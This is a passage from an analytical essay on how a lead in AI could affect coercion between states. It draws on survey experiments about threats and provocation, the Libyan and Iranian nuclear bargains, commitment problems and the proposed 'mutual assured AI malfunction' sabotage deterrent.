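Respondents then rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge the American presence even if the United States gave in. Both ratings used five-point scales from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the researchers reversed the second so that a higher score meant more trust. A four-point scale measured resolve, from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if that meant more than 100 American deaths. The appendix by Cebul and colleagues gives the effects in points on these scales.

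| What respondents judged | Effect of Chinese military superiority | Effect of Chinese restraint towards Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| China will carry out its threat (five points) | +0.40 | None (−0.01) |
| China will hold back if the United States gives in (five points) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| The United States should resist (four points) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the promise less believable, as the theory predicts. But trust fell by less than half as much as fear rose, and on balance respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism behind Goliath's curse, but the curse itself did not appear. Military superiority explained only a small part, less than 1%, of the variation in respondents' trust, and under the strictest statistical correction its effect on trust was significant only when the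 analysis controlled for respondents' characteristics.

Cebul and colleagues think extra power could reduce a state's leverage in other crises. Their typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power had plenty of room to raise that belief. If a target is already almost certain that the threat is real, p cannot rise much further, and more power mainly raises q. Growth in a narrow AI lead might therefore add to a state's leverage, while the same growth in a lead that everyone already fears might reduce it.

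Restraint had the clearer effect. China keeping a bargain once made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, without making its threat less believable. This suggests that a strong state can earn trust by showing restraint without looking weak.

The respondents were members of the public, who do not decide how to answer ultimatums. Officials tend to be more patient and better at thinking several moves ahead, so Cebul and colleagues argue that they should worry more about a strong state's next demand. Among the roughly 295 respondents over 40 with a college degree, power reduced trust by more than in the full sample (0.27 points), and its effect on resolve was no longer statistically significant. Both changes favour the theory, but the subgroup is small and is not a sample of officials.

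The scenario also limits the findings, and a better sample would not change that. Respondents were citizens of a superpower deciding about uninhabited islands that another country administers, so they had little reason to think a mistaken concession could end their own state. A weak government facing a state with a large AI lead would have reason to fear this, and its distrust might affect its decision much more.

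### Libya's bargain

Pauly's assurance dilemma is that the steps a state takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its promise to hold back less believable. Pauly adds that a coercing state may punish a compliant target without having meant to deceive it. It may have tied several demands to one punishment, so that conceding on one brings no relief. Its allies or its own legislature may be able to punish the target independently. Or the target's concession may reveal something so alarming that the coercing state decides to punish the target anyway. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein believed Iraq would be punished whether or not it complied, telling advisers that it could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

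In Libya, the challengers eventually dealt with all three problems. Muammar Gaddafi had sought nuclear weapons since the early 1970s. American aircraft bombed one of his homes in 1986, and for the next decade Washington wanted him out of power, so there was nothing to bargain about. In 1988, Libyan agents destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The United Nations and the United States imposed sanctions, but Libya kept working on the bomb.

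In 1998, the United States and Britain separated their demands. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, while American sanctions would remain until it gave up its weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects the following April, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American threats against states with secret weapons programmes much more believable. Gaddafi offered help against terrorism, but he also paid the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with ten thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Secret talks on the weapons began in March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. According to his son, Gaddafi suspected a trap in which he would give up his only deterrent and get nothing in return.

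The negotiators kept the talks with Libya secret from anyone who might wreck a deal. President Bush assigned them to the CIA, and officials who opposed a bargain, such as John Bolton, learned of the deal only after it was made. Israel, which might have bombed the Libyan sites, did not know about the talks. When a former Israeli prime minister walked into the breakfast room of the Geneva hotel where the first meeting was held, a British officer went to steer the Libyans to another floor.

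In October 2003, American and British intelligence intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure, but British and American officers flew to Tripoli and told the Libyans privately. Gaddafi's son later said that keeping it private convinced his father that the two governments were not looking for a pretext to attack. Libya let inspectors in within two weeks, though its officials still denied having a weapons programme. In November, the CIA gave them a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of that programme. Because a confession would now reveal little, Libya confessed more fully in December and handed over a warhead design.

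Days later, American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Gaddafi hesitated again and asked for assurances that he would not be next. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned him and promised a positive response if he was open about the weapons. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give them up.

Vice President Dick Cheney and others in Washington credited the invasion of Iraq. Fear certainly played a part, and so did sanctions, which had helped to cut Libya's oil output to half its 1970s peak. But the order of events supports Pauly. Each time the American threat grew, Gaddafi bought more equipment or asked for promises, and he conceded when the promises improved. This evidence is limited because nobody knows what became of the Libyan archives. Accounts of Gaddafi's thinking come mostly from his son and from the negotiators, who had an interest in saying that their diplomacy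 had worked.

In 2006, Britain and Libya signed a letter in which each renounced force against the other. That promise lasted until 2011, when American, British and other NATO aircraft intervened as Gaddafi's forces were about to attack rebels in the east of the country. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi that October.

Pauly compared the memoirs of people who took part in President Obama's decision. None of the senior officials seems to have mentioned the bargain of 2003, though a few younger staff members worried that Iran might conclude that it needed nuclear weapons. No one appears to have decided to break the promise. The people who made it had left office, and Obama's advisers were thinking about an imminent massacre.

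### Iran's demand for guarantees

Iran nevertheless accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death, so one broken promise does not make every later promise unbelievable. Pauly attributes the deal partly to the same kinds of reassurance. The Obama administration separated nuclear sanctions from those for other grievances, discouraged an Israeli attack and limited Congress's ability to block relief. In 2018, President Trump left the deal, restored the sanctions and demanded further concessions, which Iran refused.

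Pauly acknowledges that one earlier episode does not fit his theory. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Iran scaled back its organised effort to build a bomb, although nobody had offered it any assurance, and hid the remaining work in forms it could deny. An extreme threat can apparently win a partial, reversible concession even from a government that does not trust the challenger at all.

Iran now has more reasons for distrust. After the bombing of June 2025, the United States and Israel went to war with it again in late February 2026, during talks on a new nuclear deal. *Ghalibaf says no negotiations with US until Iran's ‘seven conditions’ met* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, reports that the war lasted 40 days, that a memorandum of 17 June set a ceasefire and 60 days for negotiation, and that Washington then broke its terms. By late November, Trump was threatening new attacks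 after the New Year if Iran did not reach an agreement.

According to The Express Tribune's *Iran holds firm on seven demands* (2026), Iran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar earlier that month but wanted Washington to meet seven demands first, including a guarantee against future attack. A Middle Eastern official involved in the diplomacy told The Wall Street Journal that Tehran would also want explicit assurances about Israel, according to The Yeshiva World's *ISRAEL ATTACK GUARANTEE*.

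Iran's demand for guarantees may be partly a bargaining position, since the same list includes an end to sanctions and the release of frozen money. But the assurance dilemma predicts such a demand. The attacks proved that the United States would carry out its threats, and also gave Iran grounds to think that negotiating does not keep it safe.

A state with an AI lead could use some of Pauly's remedies more easily than the negotiators of 2003 did. With better analysis of satellite images and intercepted messages, the state would know more about what a rival was hiding, so the rival would risk less by disclosing it. But AI would not stop a legislature or an ally from punishing a target that has complied, or make the next government keep the last one's promises.

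### Promises made before the power arrives

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. Their aim is to prevent a rival from starting a war out of fear, but a state that wants concessions has to overcome the same distrust. Two features of AI make this harder.

One reason, called the power shift problem, is that a promise made today has to hold after the state that made it has become far stronger. Governments usually keep their word partly because voters or other states would punish them for breaking it. But voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a state with a decisive advantage could ignore foreign anger. A deposit that the state would forfeit for breaking its promise would also deter it less as its economy grew. If an economy of $30 trillion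 grew tenfold, a $1 trillion deposit would fall from about 3% of a year's output to about 0.3%.

The other is the type shift problem, which is that a state's aims can change. New leaders take office, and existing leaders may want more once they can get it. After 1871, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck reassured Europe with a series of treaties, but his successors undid that reassurance. Rivals also have no evidence of how any government would behave with overwhelming power, because none has ever had it.

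Patell and Guest give a simple model of the type shift problem. A rival can fight now and lose c, or wait and risk losing a much larger amount, V, if the leading state turns aggressive. It will wait only if it thinks the chance of that is no greater than c/V. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival will fight when it thinks the chance is above 10%.

The same model shows which kinds of promise could work. Suppose the leading state would lose 50 by fighting a war, and dominating its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

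- **Sunk costs**, which the state pays whatever it does later, reveal nothing. A restrained government would pay up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 150, because peace also gives it time to become dominant. Spending can show that a state is willing to fight, but here the government with the worst intentions has the most to gain from seeming harmless.
- **Hand-tying**, which makes the state pay only if it breaks its promise, can work if the penalty is at least 100. Even an aggressive government would then hold back.

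A penalty that large would also solve the type shift problem, because it would restrain whoever came to power. The promise would then not depend on the character of the leaders who made it. But it is hard to find a penalty that a dominant state could not ignore.

### Which remedies exist now

Institutional limits are the most practical remedy. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty and adopt a policy against launching disarming first strikes with AI-derived weapons. Congress could require fuller reports on the Pentagon's most secret programmes, which would probably include such weapons, and insist that presidents consult it before using force. Patell and Guest think each step would be weak alone, but several together might reassure a rival.

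The American record on war powers gives a rival grounds for doubt. The law requires presidents to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. The Obama administration avoided this limit in 2011 by arguing that its air campaign in Libya, which broke the bargain with Gaddafi, did not count as hostilities. The Trump administration held that it did not need approval to bomb Iran in 2025. Such arguments would be easier to make for an AI-enabled first strike, which might be over within days and involve no soldiers. Publicising new rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready.

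A more ambitious approach is to remove the option of attacking altogether, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A developer might build AI systems that are unable to assist an attack on another country, or that always refuse to. But nobody can yet make an AI system refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check that there was no secret system without the limit, and a system with the limit might still help design a successor without it. Even an AI system restricted to peaceful science could make discoveries that are useful in war.

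Their other proposals are further from practice. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacked, though each side would have a motive to find ways to fool them. An automatic penalty could cut the power to a state's military data centres if it launched a first strike. The 2015 Iran deal had something similar, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But that penalty applied to Iran, and the United States faced no automatic penalty when it withdrew in 2018.

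Escrow is the proposal closest to being usable. A third party holds something valuable that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. This would need no new technology, but the United States would have to give up a lot of sovereignty, and a state strong enough to crush its rival might also be strong enough to take the chips back.

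| Remedy | Available now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and diplomacy | Yes | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Yes | An aggressive state would pay them too |
| Appointments, oversight and limits on the use of force | Yes, though some need new laws | A later government can reverse or evade them |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules that AI developers set for their models | Partly | Developers cannot guarantee that models obey, and can retrain them |
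| Chips in escrow abroad | Technically, but far outside normal policy | The leader might seize them |
| Hardware that blocks dangerous AI abilities | No, perhaps several years away | General research ability could still produce weapons |
| Active shields and automatic penalties | No | Either side might deceive them, and rivals could not rule out hidden replacements |

A leader that adopted the strongest of these remedies would lose some of its leverage. A weapon that can fire only in response to an attack is useful for deterrence but cannot enforce a demand for territory. The leader would therefore want to rule out destroying its rival while keeping the ability to harm it in lesser ways. The rival would then have to believe that the leader would not escalate beyond that lesser harm.

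How much reassurance a rival needs depends on what it is giving up. In the island example with the larger lead, a small fall in q was enough to make the target comply. Weak measures might lower q that much, particularly if the target thought that the challenger's lead was temporary and that it needed only to get through the next few years.

Suppose instead that the leader demands the end of the target's AI programme, which the target values at 70, compared with 20 for the island. Complying would then cost the target 100 instead of 50, and under the same threat it would comply only if q were below about 0.03. The programme may also be the target's best means of making the leader keep its word, in which case the demand itself raises q.

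## When a threat hardens the target's resistance

A threat or use of force may also anger the target and strengthen its resolve to resist. Scholars call this provocation.

A threat can fail without hardening the target's resistance. Suppose a state would lose 30 by giving up an island (v + f + h in the inequality), and a weak threat raises the left side from 0 to only 20. The state still refuses, but it is now 10 short of complying instead of 30. Now suppose the same threat is so insulting that h, the loss from being seen to yield, rises from 5 to 40. The state would then lose 65 by giving up the island, which leaves it 45 short of complying, further than if the challenger had made no threat.

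A provoked government may resist to deter later demands, but it may also fight for honour or revenge even if it expects none. *On Provocation* (Hall 2016) defines provocations as acts that state actors see as intentional and wrongful challenges to their values and goals, and that outrage them into rash, aggressive responses. In 1870, for example, Bismarck edited the report of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, and France declared war. Hall adds that outrage creates strong but temporary pressure to retaliate, so a challenger that can wait may face a calmer opponent.

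### Testing whether provocation is real

Historical examples are hard to interpret. American support for war jumped after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) considers several explanations. The attack may have put American honour and reputation at stake. But the two countries already had a deep conflict of interest, and Americans may have been willing to fight for their position in Asia before the attack but not needed to. Americans also learned something about Japan's aims and strength from the attack. People who have suffered a loss also often accept further losses so that the first will not have been in vain, whoever caused it.

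In February 2016, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang tried to separate these explanations with an experiment on 1,761 Americans. They recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone read that the United States and China disagreed about whether American forces could operate in the East China Sea, and that both were increasing their patrols. One group read nothing more, and the other four each read about a different incident. The table shows how many people in each group thought the United States should assert its claims even at various costs.

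| What the group read | Using force if necessary | Some economic cost | Some military deaths | Some risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 40% | 57% | 27% | 42% |
| China shoots down an American plane and the pilot dies | 64% | 66% | 38% | 58% |
| Chinese and American planes almost collide | 46% | 58% | 24% | 43% |
| The planes collide and the American pilot dies | 58% | 66% | 33% | 52% |
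| An American plane crashes in a storm and the pilot dies | 43% | 62% | 28% | 46% |

The first two rows show that provocation exists. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so a conflict that was already escalating cannot explain the difference. They also asked people how far they would go, instead of inferring resolve from a government's actions.

The attack could still have hardened people by changing their beliefs about China, and it did make them think China was more likely to be planning a military expansion in the area. Comparing the near miss with the collision addresses this problem, because in both versions a Chinese pilot makes several dangerous passes at an American plane and only chance decides whether the planes collide. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang call this a hypothetical natural experiment. Respondents drew similar conclusions about China's plans and strength from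 both versions, yet the collision raised support for using force by 12 percentage points and made people more willing to bear economic costs. The increases in the last two columns were small enough to be due to chance.

In the storm scenario, which serves as a placebo, an American pilot dies on duty in the same dispute, but China has nothing to do with the death. If people hardened only because they wanted to avoid wasting a life already lost, the storm should have hardened them too, but it had no significant effect on any of the four answers.

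Few respondents wanted a war. Only 9% of those who read about the attack would use force even if that risked war, compared with 5% of those who read about no incident. Even after reading about the attack, 62% would not accept any further American military deaths. A government facing such a public would feel pressure to respond forcefully, but not to fight a long war.

The researchers also asked respondents to rate the importance of six considerations from 0 to 3. The attack raised the importance of punishing China by 0.41 points, and the collision raised it by 0.23. Respondents rated honouring the dead pilot about half a point higher when a Chinese plane had caused the death than when a storm had. The attack did not make protecting America's reputation more important to them, though the collision may have done so slightly. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang conclude that revenge and honour probably hardened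 people more than the wish to deter future challenges did. They call this evidence suggestive, and respondents may have chosen reasons to justify a decision they had already made. If the conclusion is right, the side payments that Sechser recommends may do little to calm a provoked target.

Military strength mattered much less. Half the respondents read that American forces in the area were superior to China's and half that they were inferior, but this had no significant effect on any of the four measures of resolve. Cebul and colleagues found that a stronger China made Americans slightly less willing to resist. Together, the experiments suggest that a challenger's military superiority frightens a great power's public only a little, and that one death caused by the challenger could outweigh this effect.

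In the scenarios, China wanted to restrict American access but did not say what it would do if the United States refused. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of a challenger starting to hurt people than about the effects of a threat alone. Peace Science Digest's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them* concludes from the experiment that military threats often backfire. That goes too far, because the researchers set out to show only that provocation can happen, not how often.

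### Angry words and the leaders who repeat them

Words alone can also harden public opinion. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016) reports a survey experiment in which aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader made Americans more likely to approve of a successful war and less likely to approve of a peaceful deal that gave the United States less than half of a disputed territory.

In Wolford, McManus and colleagues' *War, Public Preferences, and Survey Experiments* (2017), Roseanne McManus answers that tough statements by American presidents have helped persuade real adversaries to back down. Outside an experiment, people miss much of what foreign leaders say and pay more attention to their own leaders, so a public threat may commit the challenger more than it angers the target. A threat also risks only the speaker's reputation for honesty. Experiments exaggerate the anger because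 respondents read every word, and the presidential record may exaggerate the success of tough statements if presidents speak firmly mainly when they expect the other side to yield.

Whether a foreign act angers the public also depends on what the target's own leaders say about it. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, studied this in China with two survey experiments and a natural experiment involving American naval patrols in the South China Sea. Incidents presented as provocations, whether real, exaggerated, remembered or hypothetical, increased the pressure on the Chinese government, which faced more disapproval if it then failed to act. A leader who denounces a threat therefore raises h, the loss from yielding to it.

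Leaders can limit this pressure. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after their government had explicitly threatened force, but approved of vague threats that came to nothing. According to Quek and Johnston's *Can China Back Down?*, Chinese leaders could calm the public in a crisis with Japan by threatening economic sanctions, accepting United Nations mediation or appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country. Leaders can also play down an incident at home, as Beijing did after soldiers died in clashes on the Indian border in 2020.

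Radio Free Asia's *US Navy operations risk inflaming China tensions, study says* (2025) reports that China's response to the patrols went from measured rejection to open hostility between 2016 and 2023. The patrols may have provoked this change, but the record cannot prove that they did, because relations between the United States and China worsened for many other reasons in those years.

A challenger can make it easier for a government to stay quiet by approaching it privately, as American and British officers did when they told Libya about the centrifuge parts they had seized in 2003. If a president instead boasts in public that an AI system has broken into a rival's power grid, the rival's leaders have to explain to their own people why they are giving in.

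### How provocation can make a threat more believable

A challenger might provoke its target on purpose. *Tying The Adversary's Hands* (Cho, 2018) describes provocation as one state's escalation strengthening its adversary's resolve, and traces it to anger and concern for honour. Cho argued with Haynes and Yoder in 2024 that provocation makes signalling riskier and can therefore make a signal of resolve more credible. A bluffing state has more reason than a determined one to avoid an act that might start a fight.

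Consider an invented example, separate from their model. Suppose that half the states that might demand an island are determined and would carry out their threat seven times in ten, while the other half are bluffing and never would. C is 100, q is 0.1, and the target would lose 30 by giving up the island.

Suppose first that challengers can only send a signal that offends nobody and has no downside for the sender, such as moving an AI model to a military data centre. Bluffers send it as readily as determined states do, so the target learns nothing and puts p at 0.35. The threat is worth (0.35 − 0.1) × 100 = 25, which is less than 30, so the target refuses.

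Now suppose that challengers can send armed drones along the target's coast, which outrages its public. In three targets out of four, the cost of yielding rises by 20, so giving up the island would cost 50. In the fourth it rises by 35, to 65, and the target shoots at the drones and starts a clash that costs the challenger 80. The signal then pays only for a determined state:

| Challenger | Value of the island | Average gain from sending drones |
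|---|---|---|
| Determined | 100 | 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 80 = 55 |
| Bluffing | 20 | 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 80 = −5 |

States that are bluffing don't send drones, so a target that sees drones can put p, the probability that the threat will be carried out, at 0.7. Three targets in four now comply, because they expect to lose 60 by resisting and only 50 by giving in. They are angrier than before, but they now believe the threat. One confrontation in four still ends in a clash.

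With these payoffs, the signal separates determined states from bluffers only if the chance of a clash is between 20% and about 56%. Below that range, bluffers send drones too, and above it, even determined states don't send them. The signal also fails if every target is as angry as the fourth one, because none will yield even if they are sure the threat is real.

An AI lead could weaken this kind of signal. If better drones and software cut the challenger's losses in a clash from 80 to 20, a bluffer would gain 10 on average by sending the drones (15 − 5), so the target would again learn little about the sender from their arrival. Chamberlain sees this problem in force that a state can use with little sacrifice. Sending the drones would still anger the target just as much, without making the challenger more believable.

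### Which AI-backed threats would provoke most

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang suggest, based on their review of historical cases, that incidents are more provocative when they are aggressive, damaging, disrespectful, explicit, public or intentional, especially if people die and nobody apologises. They did not test most of these features. The table applies their list and the other evidence to threats that rely on AI.

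| Feature of the threat | Probable effect on provocation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Increases it | Tested, though not separately from the damage |
| Publicity | Increases it slightly on average | Tested, with mixed results |
| Visible damage | Increases it | Inference from historical cases |
| Deniability | Reduces it only if the target's government wants to stay calm | Inference from historical cases |
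| Attack on a national system | Increases it | Inference from historical cases |
| A machine's role in the decision | Unclear | Mostly inference |

Deaths have the best experimental support as a cause of resistance, but the collision in the experiment destroyed a plane as well as killing a pilot, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A cyberattack that closes a port for an afternoon would probably provoke less resistance than a missile that kills dockworkers. A blackout is riskier because it may kill hospital patients, which the attacker cannot control. Harm without deaths can also provoke people. In three survey experiments in China, *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) found that American trade restrictions made people less willing to trade, and some wanted to retaliate specifically against the United States. Parallel experiments found the same fall in support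 for technology cooperation. Cutting off chips might therefore provoke some of the resistance that force does, though these experiments did not compare the two.

Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes a 2022 survey of 10,852 people in eleven Asian and Pacific countries and territories, in which publicising a crisis had mixed effects on support for resisting China. Respondents first read about a clash with China that both governments kept secret, during which China privately threatened force and economic punishment. They then learned that China had made the crisis public. Nearly 20% became more favourable to sending military reinforcements, and 17% became less so. Australians moved towards confrontation, while people in Japan and the Philippines became more willing to compromise. Official public threats provoked people more than street protests in China did, and in many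 countries people took the threats as a sign that China was less likely to use force. Everyone answered the same questions before and after the news, and some people might have changed their answers without it.

Chubb (2026) argues in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* that public anger can also help a challenger. In this account, a wave of online nationalism in China in 2012 drew attention to Beijing's threats and helped deter the Philippines from resisting the seizure of Scarborough Shoal. Because the Chinese government was visibly managing the anger, it could also reassure Manila that the threats were conditional. But the deterrent effect was limited, since the Philippines later took China to international arbitration and won.

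Visible damage makes it harder for the target's leaders to stay quiet. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, preferred a blockade to an airstrike partly because a sudden military move might provoke a Soviet response. A cyberattacker can cause damage that engineers will notice but the public won't, such as a brief fault in a port's software. But such a fault may not frighten the government much.

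Deniability offers a coercing state limited protection. Americans blamed Spain when the warship *Maine* sank in Havana harbour in 1898, although it was unclear whether an attack or an accident had sunk it, and the two countries were at war within months. Leaders who want a war can also exploit uncertainty. In 1964, a reported attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, which never took place, helped build support for a larger war in Vietnam. A coercing state must also let the target know whom to obey. It could admit responsibility privately and leave the public in doubt, which would help a government that wanted to yield without losing face, but a government that preferred to resist could publish the message.

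Attacks on national systems would probably provoke more resistance than attacks on a single company, because people tend to see them as attacks on the country. Before the War of 1812, Britain forced American sailors into its navy. The men were few compared with the population, but Americans saw the practice as a denial of their independence, and it contributed to the war. Interference with elections, air defences or the national power grid could arouse similar feelings. Such attacks also threaten more harm, which gives the target more reason to give in, and no evidence here shows which effect would be larger.

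**A machine's role in the decision** could either harden or soften the target's resistance. Automating a nuclear threat did not make British citizens feel significantly more threatened in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, but smaller incidents may be different. A government could blame an autonomous drone's malfunction and apologise. Public apologies eased tensions after Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat *Panay* in 1937 and after an American and a Chinese plane collided near Hainan in 2001. But people might find it more insulting to lose a soldier to a machine, or might not believe the excuse. The collision in the American experiment hardened respondents even though the Chinese pilot had not clearly meant to cause it. A state also cannot easily apologise each time it carries out a threat if it wants its threats to frighten others.

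If the target automates its military response, it could lose a chance to calm a crisis. When Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba in October 1962 and killed its pilot, Kennedy's military commanders urged him to strike back. An automated system with orders to retaliate would have done so, but Kennedy refused and offered Khrushchev a deal, which Khrushchev accepted.

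## When rivals act before the lead can be used

A lead in AI could cause a war even if the leader never demanded anything. A rival that expects to be much weaker in a few years may prefer to attack, or to sabotage the leader's AI programme, while it still can. The leader would then lose its coercive leverage before it could use it.

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree about who would win should prefer a settlement. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives the example of a strong state with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. Both would be better off if the weak state handed over about 80% of what they would be fighting for.

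In a 1995 article, James Fearon gave two main reasons why such settlements fail. The governments may disagree about who would win, because each has reason to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strengths. Or they may agree about the present balance of power but not trust each other to keep a bargain after the balance changes, which is called the commitment problem. Another political scientist, Robert Powell, later showed that this problem leads to war when power will shift so far and so fast that the rising state cannot compensate the declining one in advance.

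Suppose that an AI leader and its rival share a region that will be worth 100 over the next 25 years. They are evenly matched, and each holds half. Once the leader has built its AI into its weapons, the rival would have only a 10% chance of winning a war, and the leader could push the rival's share down to 10. If the rival fights now, it has an even chance of winning the whole region for good, which is worth 50 on average, minus the cost of the war. If it waits, it gets 10, so it prefers to fight if the war would cost it less than 40.

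Fighting would also leave the leader worse off, so it would like to promise that the rival can keep its half. Both would gain if the rival believed the promise. But the promise would have to hold after the shift in power, when the leader could break it at little risk.

The leader could instead compensate the rival in advance by lending it the leader's half of the region until the shift. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the region's value can be gained before then.

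| Value that comes before the shift | Rival gets by waiting | Rival fights if war costs less than | Rival gets if the leader also lends its half | Rival then fights if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| A tenth | 14 | 36 | 19 | 31 |
| Half | 30 | 20 | 55 | Never fights |

The leader can make concessions to keep its rivals from attacking if power shifts slowly, but not if the shift is too abrupt to leave time for them. Even in the slow case, its lead causes it to make concessions instead of obtaining them. This is why people who expect AI to improve gradually worry less about preventive war than people who expect an intelligence explosion, even if both expect the leader to end up equally far ahead.

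Doubt also makes war less likely. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will get so far ahead, and the shift would come at once, waiting is worth 30 on average, and the rival fights only if its losses from war would be less than 20. Patell and Guest think real governments would be very uncertain about a rival's future power and intentions, so even imperfect promises of restraint might keep them from attacking.

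Delaney thinks superintelligence would create an especially severe commitment problem, because nobody could punish a state for cheating once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney sees a more than 50% chance that a state which developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. A commenter on the essay who had looked into the same question put the chance below 10%.

Either side would lose far more than 40 in a full nuclear war, and probably more than the whole region is worth. A nuclear-armed rival therefore has a strong reason to look for a less damaging alternative to war.

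### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage is the easier option. They expect each great power to disable any project that seemed to threaten its survival, rather than wait for a rival to use superintelligence against it. Because every state would know this, none would try to get far ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

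A rival state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage. For example, hackers or bribed employees might corrupt a model's training so that it performed worse than expected. Training large models is unpredictable even without interference, which would help hide the damage. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then strike the data centre with missiles, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. The early steps follow the example of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

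Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that anyone could escape this threat. No state can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens a preventive strike. This is still a coercive threat in Schelling's sense, but the state that is behind in AI makes it against the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the threat as useful because a state that can credibly threaten sabotage has leverage to demand inspections of its rival's data centres.

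### Whether the threat would work

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state would lose about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. In the inequality, v would then equal C. Since p − q cannot exceed 1, the left side could never be larger than the right, and the leader would have no reason to stop.

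In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the threat would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat mainly to "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help.

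Narrowing the demand in this way answers much of the objection. Suppose the leader's whole programme is worth 70 to it, p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, so that the threat is worth 35, and f and h are 5 each. The leader will not give up the whole programme. It will give up recursion if that is worth 20, because its total loss, including f and h, would be 30, which is less than 35. But the people who most want to race expect recursion to bring the decisive advantage, so they would value it at much more than 20.

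**Observing progress.** A threat of this kind also requires each side to know how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why this is hard:

- Chips and data centres are easy to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had developed for much less than American companies were spending.
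- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- The work is spread over many laboratories. At least a dozen in the United States develop leading models.
- Spying good enough to measure a rival's progress is also good enough to steal it, so each side has reason to treat the other's spies as thieves.

Either a false alarm or a missed advance could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a new kind of model.

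Even a good intelligence service would raise mostly false alarms if breakthroughs were rare. Suppose it makes 1,000 assessments, and the rival is close to a breakthrough in 50 of them. If it recognises 80% of these, it raises 40 correct alarms. If it mistakenly raises an alarm in 10% of the other 950, it adds 95 false ones. About seven in ten alarms would be false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not close to a breakthrough.

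Hendrycks and Khoja, who credit this objection to Jason Ross Arnold, agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. But they say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, since intelligence agencies would spy on rival programmes and prepare attacks anyway. In their view, MAIM adds agreed steps of escalation and inspections that reduce the chance of error. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but a government that has publicly promised to attack would find it harder to ignore a doubtful alarm.

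**Red lines.** A government that wants to deter a rival has to make clear what it will not accept. In an article for IAPS, Delaney writes that AI has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear launch. A leader could add computing power and automate research little by little, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think AI is arguably already speeding up its own development in an early form, because AI agents now do so much of the programming behind new models. If so, developers may cross the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose without anyone being able to say when.

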